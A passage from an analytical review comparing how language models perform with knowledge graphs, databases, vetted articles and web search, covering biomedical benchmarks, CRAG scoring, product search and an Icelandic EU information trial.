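Another test combined 24 textbook pairings of a disease with its drug and 80 invented facts in one graph. Every model scored 100 percent on the textbook facts with or without the graph. The graph raised their scores on the invented facts from between 22.5 and 32.5 percent to 100 percent. A simple lookup program with no language model also answered everything correctly. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that grounding helps only when the deciding fact lies outside the model's training.

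Invented facts are also the easiest case for a lookup, because the graph contained every answer and the questions followed its links. A hospital's own records would have gaps and inconsistent names. The researchers say a trial on a real private clinical graph has yet to be done.

The gain also did not depend on having a graph. For 40 more invented facts, found only in a written document, models scored 100 percent both when they received the relevant passage as plain text and when the system first extracted the facts into a graph. With the graph, 80 questions took 40 model calls instead of 80, because the system stored each fact after its first use, labeled as coming from an outside document.

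### Why the weakest model gained so little

The explanation that models already know what is in a public graph fits GPT-5.2, which missed only 11 of the 150 exam questions. It is less convincing for GPT-4.1 nano, which missed 43. That model had much more room to improve, yet the agent's lookups reduced its errors by only two.

One possibility is that the lookups seldom returned the fact needed to answer the question. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru describe 82 percent of the agent's queries as correct or successful, but they define this as the share that returned any rows, and the Wikidata tests showed that a wrong query can return rows too. They mention a case in which the agent found the right antibiotics for diphtheria, but they don't count how often the rows contained that kind of fact.

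Another possibility is that the errors came from misjudgment rather than gaps in knowledge. Exam questions of this type often describe a patient and ask what to do next. If a model gets the diagnosis wrong, a list of drugs for the wrong disease will not improve its answer.

So *f* may have been close to zero for nano, whatever the value of *m*. The test with textbook facts can't settle this, because the models already scored 100 percent and couldn't improve, but it does show that lookup spoiled none of those answers. To test redundancy properly, researchers would need to take questions that a model gets wrong, confirm that the graph contains the missing fact, and then try the lookup.

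### The disputed score of 88

The exam study began as a response to *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which compared general models with two specialised assistants for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. A later version of that paper, with newer models, appeared in *Nature Medicine*. According to the medical publisher JMIR, both companies criticised it, and OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. In *Nature Medicine*'s *Peer Review File*, one reviewer of the first draft had also found "fundamental flaws that undermine the validity of its conclusions".

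Mandarapu and Kunkunuru examined a narrower problem, the reported score of 88 on HealthBench, which grades written answers against criteria set by doctors. An answer's score is the points it earns, minus any penalties, divided by the most it could earn. For example, if the criteria offer 20 points and an answer earns 13 but loses 4 for dangerous advice, it scores 9 out of 20, or 45 percent. The full benchmark has many criteria per question and includes penalties. A subset called Consensus is much easier, with only a few criteria per question and no penalties.

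GPT-5.2 scored 46.5 on the full benchmark and 90.9 on Consensus, the easier subset, with a margin of error that includes 88. The published figure of 88 therefore almost certainly comes from Consensus. The same tool may still have done best, but a reader who took 88 for a score on the full benchmark would think the answers far more complete than they were.

The paper also argues that no model could score 88 on the full benchmark, because the "ideal" answers supplied with it score only about 47. This argument is weaker, because GPT-5.2 beat the ideal answers on Consensus, where they scored about 82. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also had to fix a fault in the marking software, which lowered scores by confusing a "not met" verdict with an unreadable reply.

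### Gene names, variants and sequences

Results on GeneTuring, a genetics benchmark, are very different. *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* (Shang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes its current version, which has 1,600 questions in 16 groups of 100. Some ask for a gene's official name or the chromosome it is on. Others ask which genes are linked to a disease or which species a DNA sequence comes from, and some ask for a program that would find out.

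The researchers marked 48,000 answers from ten systems by hand. Three of the systems used GPT-4o, one on its own, one in ChatGPT with web access, and one in SeqSnap, a tool the team connected to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). This allows an unusually direct comparison between the web and a structured source, because the systems answered the same questions using the same family of model. The table also includes three SeqSnap scores from a later comparison by Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues (2026), in *GeneGenie*. These scores cover the two kinds of question about official names and the questions about gene locations.

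| The question asks for | GPT-4o with web access | GPT-4o with NCBI databases |
|---|---|---|
| A gene's official name, from its code in the Ensembl database | 99% | 0% |
| A gene's official name, from an alias | Best of all systems | 26% |
| The chromosome a gene is on | Best of all systems | 36% |
| The chromosome a one-letter DNA variant is on | Almost none right | 100% |
| The chromosome a stretch of human DNA comes from | Near zero or declined | 92% |
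| The species a stretch of DNA comes from | Near zero or declined | 85% |
| The DNA sequence at a given position | Unable | 100% |

GPT-4o alone got 99 percent of the Ensembl conversions wrong, but with web access it got almost all of them right. Many web pages list gene names and codes, but far fewer mention a rare variant, and web access made little difference on variants. To locate a stretch of DNA, a system has to compare it with whole genomes, which NCBI's BLAST program does and a web search does not.

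SeqSnap probably scored zero because of how its makers connected it to NCBI, not because NCBI lacks the data, since the answer key for the alias questions came from NCBI itself. Its makers describe connections for variants, for matching sequences and for fetching DNA by position, but none for gene names, so it apparently did not look the names up when the web outscored it. GeneGenie, which Abdelsalam and colleagues built around several databases, converted 98 percent of the Ensembl codes.

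SeqSnap had the highest overall score, which deducted a point for each completely wrong answer, and GPT-4o with web access came second. The comparison somewhat favoured SeqSnap because NCBI also supplied the answer key for the variant questions.

An earlier system, *GeneGPT* (2023), also suggested that database tools might serve biomedical users better than web pages. On nine groups of questions from the original GeneTuring, it averaged 0.83 out of 1, against 0.44 for Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026), in *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, rebuilt it with GPT-4o mini because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models. In one configuration, the new model often wrote its requests in the wrong format, and its score for placing human DNA fell from 0.42 to 0.07. In another, most scores rose, and the remaining errors came mainly from answers that NCBI did not have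 and from replies so long that the model lost track of the question.

Newer models still did much worse without databases and software tools. Abdelsalam and colleagues tested six models on all 1,600 questions. The best one working from memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 253 right. With databases and tools, the six got between 952 and 1,158 right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best.

Part of that gap comes from wording, because an answer had to match the key exactly and only the version with tools received instructions about format. But two language models that graded the answers for substance also scored the tool version more than four points higher, on average, on a ten-point scale.

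The tools could also make answers worse. The six models with tools had a median score of 8 percent on questions about whether a gene codes for a protein. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation. Abdelsalam and colleagues blame the low scores on ambiguous entries in NCBI's gene database and poor instructions to the model.

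### Public facts that models do not retain

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru explain their exam result by arguing that public facts are redundant because models have trained on them. The GeneTuring results conflict with this explanation. Gene names are public too, and Shang and colleagues think the models' training text likely included much of what the benchmark covers, yet GPT-4o got nearly every Ensembl code wrong. A model may not retain a fact from its training text, especially when the fact is an arbitrary code that looks like thousands of others.

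The rule holds if "outside training" means "not something the model can reliably recall". But under that definition it gives developers little guidance, because they can't tell what a model will recall by checking whether the data was public. They have to test the model on the questions they expect.

A model's expressed uncertainty is a poor guide to when it needs to look something up. The systems often responded that they could not place a DNA sequence, but they seldom did so when converting gene names, where most gave wrong answers instead. If a developer relied on such a model to trigger its own lookups, it would probably skip many that it needed.

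Tools can help even when the model has already learned the relevant facts. To translate a gene into a protein, a system reads the DNA three letters at a time and looks up each triplet in a standard table of 64 entries. GPT-4o has almost certainly learned this table, but the difficulty is applying it hundreds of times without a mistake. SeqSnap, which had no translation tool, got only 11 percent of the translations right, while every model in GeneGenie exceeded 99 percent by passing the sequence to ordinary software.

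Better models may need less of this help, since o1-preview outscored GPT-4 equipped with Wolfram|Alpha. None of these biomedical tests includes a model from late 2026. Such a model might write its own translation program, but it would still need a source for the position of a rare variant.

### What exam accuracy leaves out

Lookup can help the reader even where it doesn't improve a score. When a model retrieves the right drug from a named record instead of recalling it, the reader can check that record. Developers can also use a graph to screen an answer after the model has written it, which the exam did not test.

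In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these qualities separately. They had 149 US doctors compare unlabelled answers from OpenEvidence and three general models with web search: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. On real questions from doctors, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points for accuracy and 38.8 points for the quality of its sources. Its answers were also rated easier to verify.

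The verification result deserves the least weight, because doctors who rated the same pair of answers agreed on it only slightly more than expected by chance, and in the main analysis they saw the text without its citations. OpenEvidence ran the survey using questions from its own users, and only 1.2 percent of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. The systems differed in much more than their sources, so the study can't show that better sources caused the lead. It does show that a tool's advantage can vary with which quality doctors rate, and a single accuracy score would hide that variation.

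Exam accuracy is also weak evidence that a model's answers are current. MedQA has a fixed answer key, so a model can keep scoring well with advice that has since changed. A lookup can correct outdated advice only if someone updates the source. GeneGenie, published in August 2026, used a list of links between genes and diseases downloaded in September 2025. Its instructions gave that list priority over live results, so the older list could override a link confirmed between those dates.

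A model can also answer correctly without the knowledge the answer seems to require. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked the models about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training. The models chose the right drug about 84 percent of the time, mainly from clues in the names. For example, a name ending in "-penem" indicates an antibiotic, which is a good guess for a urinary infection. The name pivekimab sunirine gives no such clue that the drug treats a rare blood cancer, and without the graph the models chose it correctly in only one of 12 attempts.

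A doctor reading the answers could not have told which ones were guesses. Adding citations would not fully solve this, since a model may guess an answer and then cite a retrieved record that agrees with it. Researchers could test for this by changing the drug named in the record. If the model's answer stayed the same, the record was not the reason for it.

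## Web pages and a knowledge graph used together

Most of the tests so far gave a model one outside source at a time. In practice, a system can search the web and query a database for the same question, and must then select which result to use. Meta built CRAG (Comprehensive RAG Benchmark) to measure how much a knowledge graph adds to web pages.

### The questions and the scoring

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 4,409 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general subjects. The team made 1,984 of them from graph data by filling templates such as "what is the first album of [music artist]?" with famous and obscure names. People wrote the other 2,425 as questions that a web search could answer. Some questions need a count, a comparison or a complete list. Others assume something false, such as that Taylor Swift has made a rap album, and the system should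 point this out.

The answers change at different speeds:

| How often the answer changes | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | Costco's stock price today | 10% |
| Up to daily | When the Lakers play tonight | 13% |
| Up to yearly | Who won the Grammy last year | 23% |
| Never | A person's date of birth | 54% |

For each question, the team saved up to 50 pages from a real search engine. They also built a simulated knowledge graph of 2.6 million entities, including decoys with similar names. In the first task, a system gets five pages. The second task adds the graph, and the third provides the graph and all the saved pages.

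A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, a scheme that Wedge and colleagues later adapted. Yang and colleagues call the average score "truthfulness", and it equals the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

### More right answers and a lower score

GPT-4 Turbo's results show how the penalty can reverse a ranking:

| GPT-4 Turbo with | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
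|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 20.0 |
| 5 pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 7.7 |
| 5 pages and the graph | 41.3% | 25.1% | 33.6% | 16.2 |
| 50 pages and the graph | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% | 13.4 |

On 1,000 questions, the model working from memory would get 335 right and 135 wrong, for 200 points. With 50 pages and the graph, it would get 436 right and 301 wrong, for 135 points. The second system is ten percentage points more accurate but scores lower because it gives 101 more right answers and 166 more wrong ones. It would score higher only if each wrong answer subtracted less than about 0.61 points (101 divided by 166).

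The runners-up in a 2024 competition based on CRAG saw a similar reversal. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* that instructing their system to reason step by step lowered its share of right answers from 53.3 to 46.8 percent. But the instruction also cut wrong answers from 24.8 to 15.5 percent, so the score rose from 28.5 to 31.2.

They nevertheless criticise the scoring, arguing that CRAG's designers don't justify the size of the penalty for wrong answers and that a system could do acceptably by always replying "I don't know", which would score zero. One of the simple systems in their own tests got 35 percent right and 42 percent wrong, so it would have ranked below a system that never answered.

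Scoring by accuracy alone has the opposite fault, because it does not penalize wrong guesses. *TruthRL* (2025) describes experiments in which training a small Llama model for accuracy on CRAG almost eliminated its abstentions. The training did little to reduce wrong answers and sometimes increased them.

### What the graph added

When the knowledge graph was added to five web pages, GPT-4 Turbo gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Llama 3 70B improved too, but by only about two points on each measure. Yang and colleagues think the graph helped because its facts are brief and precise. Increasing the number of pages from five to 50 then led to more right answers but also more wrong ones. Yang and colleagues write that scores rose again with 50 pages, but their table shows a rise only for Llama.

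These systems put everything they retrieved into the model's input until it reached a set limit. The competition entries handled the graph more carefully and gained much more from it. *Winning Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 24* (Xia, Chen and Gao, 2024) reports that the winning team, db3, scored 28.4 with five pages, 42.7 with the graph added, and 47.8 with 50 pages and the graph. The five-page entry also used public tables of Oscar winners, Grammy winners, films and company figures, so the 14-point gain may understate what the graph adds to web pages alone.

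The graph helped db3 most with finance and with facts that change daily or faster. A saved page rarely contains a share's current price, whereas CRAG's graph includes a price history that a program can request.

Retrieval also helped more with less famous subjects. On questions made from the graph, giving GPT-4 Turbo both web pages and the graph raised its truthfulness by 7 points for moderately known subjects and 6 for obscure ones, but lowered it by 4 for famous ones. This fits the biomedical tests, where lookup helped little when the model already knew the answer. GPT-4 Turbo's overall score fell, so the losses must have come mainly from the questions people wrote for web search.

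CRAG favours the graph because 45 percent of its questions come from graph data. Yang and colleagues estimate that the 50 pages contained the answer to 93 percent of the web questions but only 74 percent of the graph questions. The results therefore show that a graph can fill gaps in web search, but not how often it would do so for ordinary users.

### How the best entries chose a source

Db3's system produced one answer from the graph and another from the web. It used the web answer only when the graph answer was "I don't know", because the team had found web pages noisier. This rule works only if the model abstains when the graph returns nothing useful, so the team fine-tuned the model to abstain. They labelled a training question with the correct answer if the model already answered it correctly or if the retrieved text contained the answer. They labelled most of the rest "I don't know".

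Ouyang and colleagues used a classifier to sort questions by subject. After retrieval, their system gave the model only the graph's results for sports and finance, only web pages for general questions, and both for films and music. It also replaced its answer with "I don't know" when a question concerned a fast-changing fact and the system had no live data on the subject. They report that this crude rule greatly reduced wrong answers.

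Both teams put much of their effort into query translation. When Ouyang and colleagues removed the step that turns words such as "yesterday" into dates, their score fell from 31.2 to 18.5. Xia and colleagues replaced the graph's original requests with a simpler set that a small model could fill in. They wrote the program that reads these requests to suit the practice questions and acknowledge that it may work less well on other questions.

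### CRAG since 2024

These scores are out of date, but nobody appears to have published a result on the full benchmark for a model from late 2026. *CacheRAG* (April 2026) still uses the 2024 winners for comparison.

The best later result covers only the graph questions. In *KERAG*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) report 73.2 percent accuracy and a truthfulness of 52.9, compared with truthfulness scores of 45.8 for Ouyang and colleagues' system and 33.7 for db3's, which used a much smaller model. Asked which of J. K. Rowling's books relate to magic, KERAG retrieves most of what the graph holds about Rowling and her books, leaves out clearly irrelevant kinds of fact, and has the model read the rest. An ordinary, more exact query might look for books whose "topic" field contains "magic", and would miss a book that has no such field or that mentions magic only in its description.

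Meta's successor to CRAG uses photographs, most taken with smart glasses. A user might look at a car and ask what it costs. In *CRAG-MM* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues report that a GPT-5 system with web search got 62.7 percent of single questions right and 30.5 percent wrong, for a score of 32.2. A Gemini system got 58.2 percent right but scored 19.5, about the same as a competition winner that got only 29.3 percent right but usually abstained when unsure. This comparison is approximate because the winner was scored on a different set of test questions.

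The graph added less here than in CRAG. GPT-5 mini scored 18.4 from memory, 22.5 with the graph, and 31.5 with the graph and web pages. The graph contained 93 percent of the things users asked about, but a search with the whole photograph found the right one only 52 percent of the time. The main obstacle was identifying the object in the photograph.

### When to query and when to read

*Query Symbolically or Retrieve Semantically?* (2026), by Czyżnikiewicz, Tuora and colleagues at Samsung, compares the two routes on the same material from Samsung's UK online shop. The researchers saved 2,162 product pages and wrote 117 questions about them. They turned the specification tables into a knowledge graph that a program could query, and indexed the descriptions for text search. The scores below measure how well each system's list of products matched the correct list, where 1 is perfect.

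| Route | Score |
|---|---|
| Text search only | 0.136 |
| Query only | 0.321 |
| A model chooses one route | 0.303 |
| A model chooses, with text search if the query returns nothing | 0.357 |
| Both results together | 0.367 |
| Query first, with text search if it returns nothing | 0.372 |

Having a model choose the route in advance did slightly worse than always using the query. A wrong choice left the system without the other source, and the query succeeded for only about half the questions. Adding a fallback fixed much of this. But the fallback starts only when the query returns nothing, so it can't help when a badly written query returns the wrong products.

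Most of the questions are about specifications, which favours the query-first rule. Czyżnikiewicz and colleagues expect that letting a model choose, with text search as a fallback, would suit a more balanced set of questions.

The reasons for preferring one route depend on what the question asks for:

| Question | Better route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many Oscars did Meryl Streep win? | Query | A program can count every matching record |
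| Who started performing earlier, Adele or Ed Sheeran? | Query | The two dates are in the same field |
| Which TVs have HDMI 2.1 and a refresh rate above 120Hz? | Query | A program can check every product |
| Which phone would suit an elderly person? | Text | No field records what suits whom |
| Why did a company's share price fall? | Text | Explanations rarely fit into fields |
| Which country owns a disputed island? | Text | A page can set out both claims |

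Text search is poor at producing complete lists because it returns a fixed number of passages that resemble the question. If 30 televisions meet the conditions and the search returns ten passages, the model has no sign that 20 are missing. A knowledge graph query checks every television in the graph, although its list is only as complete as the data. Some comparisons are hard even with a query, and questions that compared whole families of products were difficult for every system in the Samsung study.

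Either source can be better for recent information. A live database is better than a web page saved an hour ago for finding the current price of a share, but a news report about an event that happened this morning may exist before anyone has added the event to a database.

A graph can also help a model find the right text. In the Wikipedia experiment by Wedge and colleagues, the graph recorded how the articles are organised. The model rarely used the tools that follow links between articles, and never used the one that finds the shortest path between two articles. It mostly looked up an article's section titles and then read the sections it needed. The improvement over plain text search therefore seems to have come from something like a table of contents, and provides little evidence about querying facts. Neo4j, which makes the graph database they used, funded the project, though the researchers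 say it did not influence the study.

### How many subjects each source covers

Combining sources is most useful when each covers subjects the other lacks. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. They then picked 1,000 subjects at random and looked for evidence in Wikipedia and on 133 selected web domains, including government sites, academic publishers and news agencies.

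| | Wikipedia | Selected web domains |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects with usable evidence | 56.7% | 77.9% |
| Claims supported, for those subjects | 68.4% | 56.5% |
| Claims contradicted | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Claims that the evidence could not settle | 30.5% | 42.8% |

The web domains had evidence for 311 of the 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia, so Wikipedia and the web domains together covered 878 of the 1,000 subjects. Of those 878, 99 had evidence only in Wikipedia.

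The web's lead is much smaller for individual claims. Wikipedia supported about 39 percent of the claims in an average article and the web domains about 44 percent (the product of the first two rows, counting articles without any evidence as zero). One reason may be that the researchers used a full Wikipedia article but no more than three web pages per subject. A source can therefore cover a subject but lack the particular fact a user wants.

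The researchers chose the domains for quality, so these figures don't measure the open web. The subjects also came from the model and may differ from what people ask about. A follow-up, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), warns that a claim without enough evidence is not necessarily false. A system that treated every missing record as a refutation would reject many true statements.

### Why precision is not enough

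The tests above score each answer as a whole or compare it with a complete list. Many tests of longer answers instead measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. An answer that gives one correct fact when ten are relevant has a precision of 100 percent but covers only 10 percent of the relevant facts.

In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) tested leading models with data on 157 races, for which a complete set of relevant facts was available. Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but covered only 46% of the relevant facts. It came last on F1, which combines precision and coverage. The effect also appeared in weather forecasts.

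On the open web, researchers can measure precision much more easily than coverage, because for most questions nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts. This can make a cautious system look better than it is. A structured source makes coverage easier to check, at least against its own contents.

### When a page and a database disagree

Neither of the leading CRAG entries compared its sources. Db3's system used the web only when the graph gave no answer, so it could not detect conflicts between the two. For questions about films and music, Ouyang and colleagues gave the model both sources and relied on it to resolve any differences. There seems to be no study devoted to conflicts between web pages and databases.

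The system should compare the two values' dates, units and definitions to check whether they measure the same thing before it treats one as an error. The two official growth rates for Britain in late 1973, for example, differed only because they covered different periods.

If the conflict remains, the database is not always the better source. An agency's current table is better for its own statistics, because a web page may quote a figure that the agency has since revised. But Wikidata's entry for Roku's headquarters was out of date, so a recent company page would have been more reliable. Agreement between sources can also mislead, because one may have copied the other.

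Disagreement between sources should also make a system less confident, even in the better source. Suppose, for illustration, that a database is right 95 percent of the time and a web page 80 percent, that their errors are independent, and that two wrong values never match. The sources will disagree on 24 percent of questions. Only the database will be right on 19 percent of all questions, only the page on 4 percent, and neither on 1 percent. So when they disagree, the database is right 19 times out of 24, or about 79 percent of the time.

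Under CRAG's scoring, the system should still give the database's value, because an answer is worth giving whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the system would need to be at least 80 percent sure. Below that, it should show both values with their sources and dates, or abstain.

CRAG is not well suited to testing this. For questions about fast-changing facts, its developers saved the pages and graph data at the same time, so it probably contains fewer conflicts caused by outdated records than a live service would encounter.

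## An Icelandic public service with vetted articles and web search

Evrópuvefur, a website that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union, publishes articles written by experts and approved by editors. Unlike Wikidata, which is structured but open to anyone, the site holds ordinary prose, with no fields for a program to query. A trial of the site in 2026 therefore tested vetted content that was not structured.

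The Icelandic government funds Evrópuvefur, but the University of Iceland runs the site independently of it. The site opened in 2011, while Iceland was negotiating to join the EU, and went largely dormant after the talks stopped in 2013. In 2026, the government announced plans for a vote on 29 August on resuming the talks (*Government proposes referendum on whether to return to EU accession talks*, 2026). Voters said no by 52.8 to 47.2 percent (Euronews, *Iceland says 'No'*, 2026). Before the vote, the university was preparing to revive the site with AI-written answers, and it compared two ways of producing them.

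### How the trial worked

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 287 questions for it from material on esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking site about the referendum. The questions covered topics such as common misconceptions and comparisons with Norway, and most required reasoning rather than a single fact.

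A Gemini model answered each question twice. For one answer, a program searched about 670 vetted Evrópuvefur articles, all from 2011 to 2013, and gave the model those closest in meaning to the question. For the other, the model ran its own web searches and chose which pages to cite.

Five students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers against seven yes-or-no criteria. They could also flag any cited source they thought unfit. Between early May and the start of July they completed 551 evaluations of 449 answers, of which 262 came from the vetted route and 187 from the web route.

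### More answers from the web, better ones from the articles

The table gives the share of evaluations that met each criterion, first for all evaluations and then only for those where the reviewer found that the question had been answered.

| Criterion | Vetted, all | Web, all | Vetted, answered | Web, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
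| Sources relevant | No significant difference | No significant difference | 78% | 65% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Fit to publish with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

Among answered questions, the difference in factual accuracy was not statistically significant, but the vetted route scored significantly higher on the other three criteria. This comparison probably favours the vetted route because it leaves out the many questions that the articles could not answer, which may have been harder. Einarsson and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

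The web route still produced more usable drafts. By these percentages, reviewers found an answer that both addressed the question and was fit to publish in about 66 percent of its evaluations, compared with about 42 percent for the vetted route. Of the 179 questions that reviewers assessed on both routes, web search answered 82 that the articles did not, and the articles answered 8 that web search did not.

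### When the articles had no answer

When the articles lacked the material, the model's answer usually stated this. Of the vetted evaluations that failed the first criterion, 87 percent were of answers with such a statement. The reviewers' form counted these answers as failures, whereas CRAG's scoring would rank them above a wrong answer. They also lowered the vetted route's other scores. The published percentages imply that reviewers did not give the mark for factual accuracy in nearly half of the vetted evaluations that found no answer.

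The two sets of instructions explain some of the difference between the routes. On the vetted route, the researchers told the model to say when the articles did not contain enough information. The web instructions did not include this, and only about 1 percent of web answers had a similar statement. Adding it might have changed little, since web search nearly always finds something on the subject, but the trial can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the source.

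A model can thus detect a gap in a collection of prose, but it has to judge this from the text, and that judgment was not clear-cut. The statement about missing information appeared in 70 percent of vetted answers, well above the share that reviewers found unanswered, so the model must often have added it to answers they accepted.

### Articles from 2013

Nobody had updated the articles since 2013, yet reviewers flagged an outdated source in only 6 percent of vetted answers (16 of 262). One likely reason is that questions about later events matched no article, so the model declined to answer them. Explanations of how EU institutions work also age slowly.

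The collection's age doesn't fully explain the gaps in coverage. The vetted route left 55 percent of questions about historical context unanswered, but only 31 percent of those about the referendum itself. This difference may be chance, since there were only 12 questions about the referendum, but it suggests that the collection was too small as well as too old.

Like Wikidata's entry for Roku's headquarters, an approved article can become wrong without anyone changing it. The instructions for the vetted route did not require the model to mention an article's age. Showing the date beside each citation would be an easy improvement, while having experts review 670 articles again would take a lot of staff time.

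### What the reviewers flagged

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35 percent of web answers (65 of 187). Web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, and reviewers flagged about one citation in ten. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance.

The 35 and 6 percent figures are not directly comparable because reviewers could flag web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and vetted articles only as outdated, since editors had already approved them. The criterion on relevant sources applied to both routes. Even among answered questions, 22 percent of vetted evaluations and 35 percent of web evaluations failed it, which suggests that the 6 percent figure misses some problems.

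Reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy even if its content was correct. In 77 comments on flagged web sources, they objected to a partisan outlet 17 times and to an opinion piece 16 times, and asked for a primary source instead of a secondary one 15 times. One reviewer thought all the information on a page was correct but had never heard of the site. Another flagged a page where the model had used it for facts, but found it suitable elsewhere as evidence of what people were saying in the debate.

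### Why a flagged answer reads as well as any other

Web answers with a flagged source did not differ significantly from the others in how they read.

| Criterion | With a flagged source | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 90% | 93% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 73% | 83% |
| Keeps to the subject | 90% | 95% |
| Free of hallucinations | 84% | 92% |
| Sources relevant | 33% | 81% |
| Fit to publish with minor edits | 47% | 81% |

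This is probably because the model writes every sentence itself, while the reliability of the answer depends on the page it uses. Its Icelandic is much the same whether it is summarising a ministry's report or a campaigner's column. The search picks pages that match the subject of the question, and the column may match it very well. Neither the search nor the model checks whether the page is trustworthy.

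The flagged answers scored lower on all four of the first criteria, and 65 flagged answers are too few to rule out a modest difference, so Einarsson and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that fluency and topical fit "carry no signal" about the sources. They also suggest that a reviewer's overall judgment reflects some of the problem, since far fewer flagged answers seemed fit to publish. But the reviewers made that judgment in the same sitting as they flagged the sources, so it doesn't show that an editor who read only the text would have noticed the problem.

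Ordinary readers are less likely to look at the sources. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links.

### A list of trusted domains

The web route produced these flags even though the researchers had given the model a long list of preferred domains that esbvaktin.is rates highly, such as EU institutions, the Icelandic parliament and Reuters, and had advised it to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

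To measure the effect of the list, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer the 287 questions twice more, once with the full instructions and once without the part on choosing sources. With the list, 21 percent of 1,183 citations (about 250) went to a listed domain, compared with 12 percent of 1,330 (about 160) without it.

The researchers did not test why the effect was so small, but the set-up suggests some reasons. The list was only text in the model's instructions. The search tool still covered the whole web, and the model could cite only pages that the tool returned. The instructions also allowed other reputable sources where the list fell short. This must have happened often, because many of the listed domains, such as those of Croatia's central bank and an Irish fishing magazine, contain little about an Icelandic debate.

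The list also leaves out good sources, so the 21 percent measures adherence to the list rather than quality. It omits RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, and esbvaktin.is, the domain that the reviewed web answers cited most. The researchers left out Evrópuvefur itself because they wanted to test pages from elsewhere. The list does include the website of the European Movement in Ireland, although one reviewer flagged an article as not neutral because the European Movement had published it.

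A developer could enforce such a list by restricting the search tool to the listed domains. The web route would then resemble the vetted one, with safer sources and probably more unanswered questions. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of this for a public service, because whoever maintained the list would gain editorial power over what citizens read. They suggest letting users choose which domains a search may cover, and adding Evrópuvefur's own articles to the web route as an easy first step.

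### Same model, different newspapers

The extra runs used the same model, questions and search tool as the site's own web route, with nearly identical instructions. Surprisingly, the model still cited very different Icelandic news outlets.

| Citations to | Site's web route | Extra run with the list | Extra run without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| RÚV | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Vísir, a news portal | 33 | 107 | 121 |
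| mbl.is, a newspaper's site | 12 | 51 | 64 |
| Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster opposed to EU membership | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Fréttin.is, an alternative news site | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Einarsson and colleagues identify two differences between the set-ups. In the extra runs the model returned its citations as a structured list, whereas on the site it wrote them at the end of its answer. The runs also took place a few days apart. The way citations were counted may explain some of the change, because in the extra runs the researchers traced the search tool's redirect links to their final pages. But that alone seems unlikely to hide every citation of RÚV.

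The outlets cited on the site's web route had audiences to the right of the Icelandic public, while those cited in the extra runs had audiences that matched it. An institution that checked its sources in one set-up and then changed the output format could therefore unknowingly end up with a different political mix. Sources can also differ between products from a single company. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit that found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini.

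### How much the reviews can support

The reviewers knew the subject, but they were students (one bachelor's, three master's and one doctoral), and they often applied the standards of a university essay. In several comments, they criticised a page for not being academically sound. They had to see the sources to judge them, so they could also see which route had produced an answer. A reviewer who expected the university's own articles to be better may have marked them more generously.

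Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer. On those, reviewers agreed about factual accuracy 76 percent of the time but about fitness to publish only 63 percent. The vetted route had its largest lead among answered questions on fitness to publish, so that lead rests on the least consistent judgments. Two reviewers each flagged a source on only six answers, too few to estimate how reliable the flags are.

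Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in EU affairs might appear to favour the EU. A national survey of media use offers a partial check. Útvarp Saga and the business paper Viðskiptablaðið have equally right-leaning audiences, but reviewers flagged Útvarp Saga 12 times and none of the 11 citations of Viðskiptablaðið. This counts against a simple left-wing bias but doesn't rule out a bias on the EU itself, because Útvarp Saga's audience is more nationalist. The survey does support the reviewers' low opinion of Útvarp Saga, which only 15 percent of respondents rated as politically independent, compared with 62 percent for RÚV.

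The trial covers one service in a language with about 370,000 speakers. Many of these questions have few reliable pages in Icelandic, which creates a data void that planted pages can fill. A similar trial in English might find better web sources.

### Whether citations support the answer

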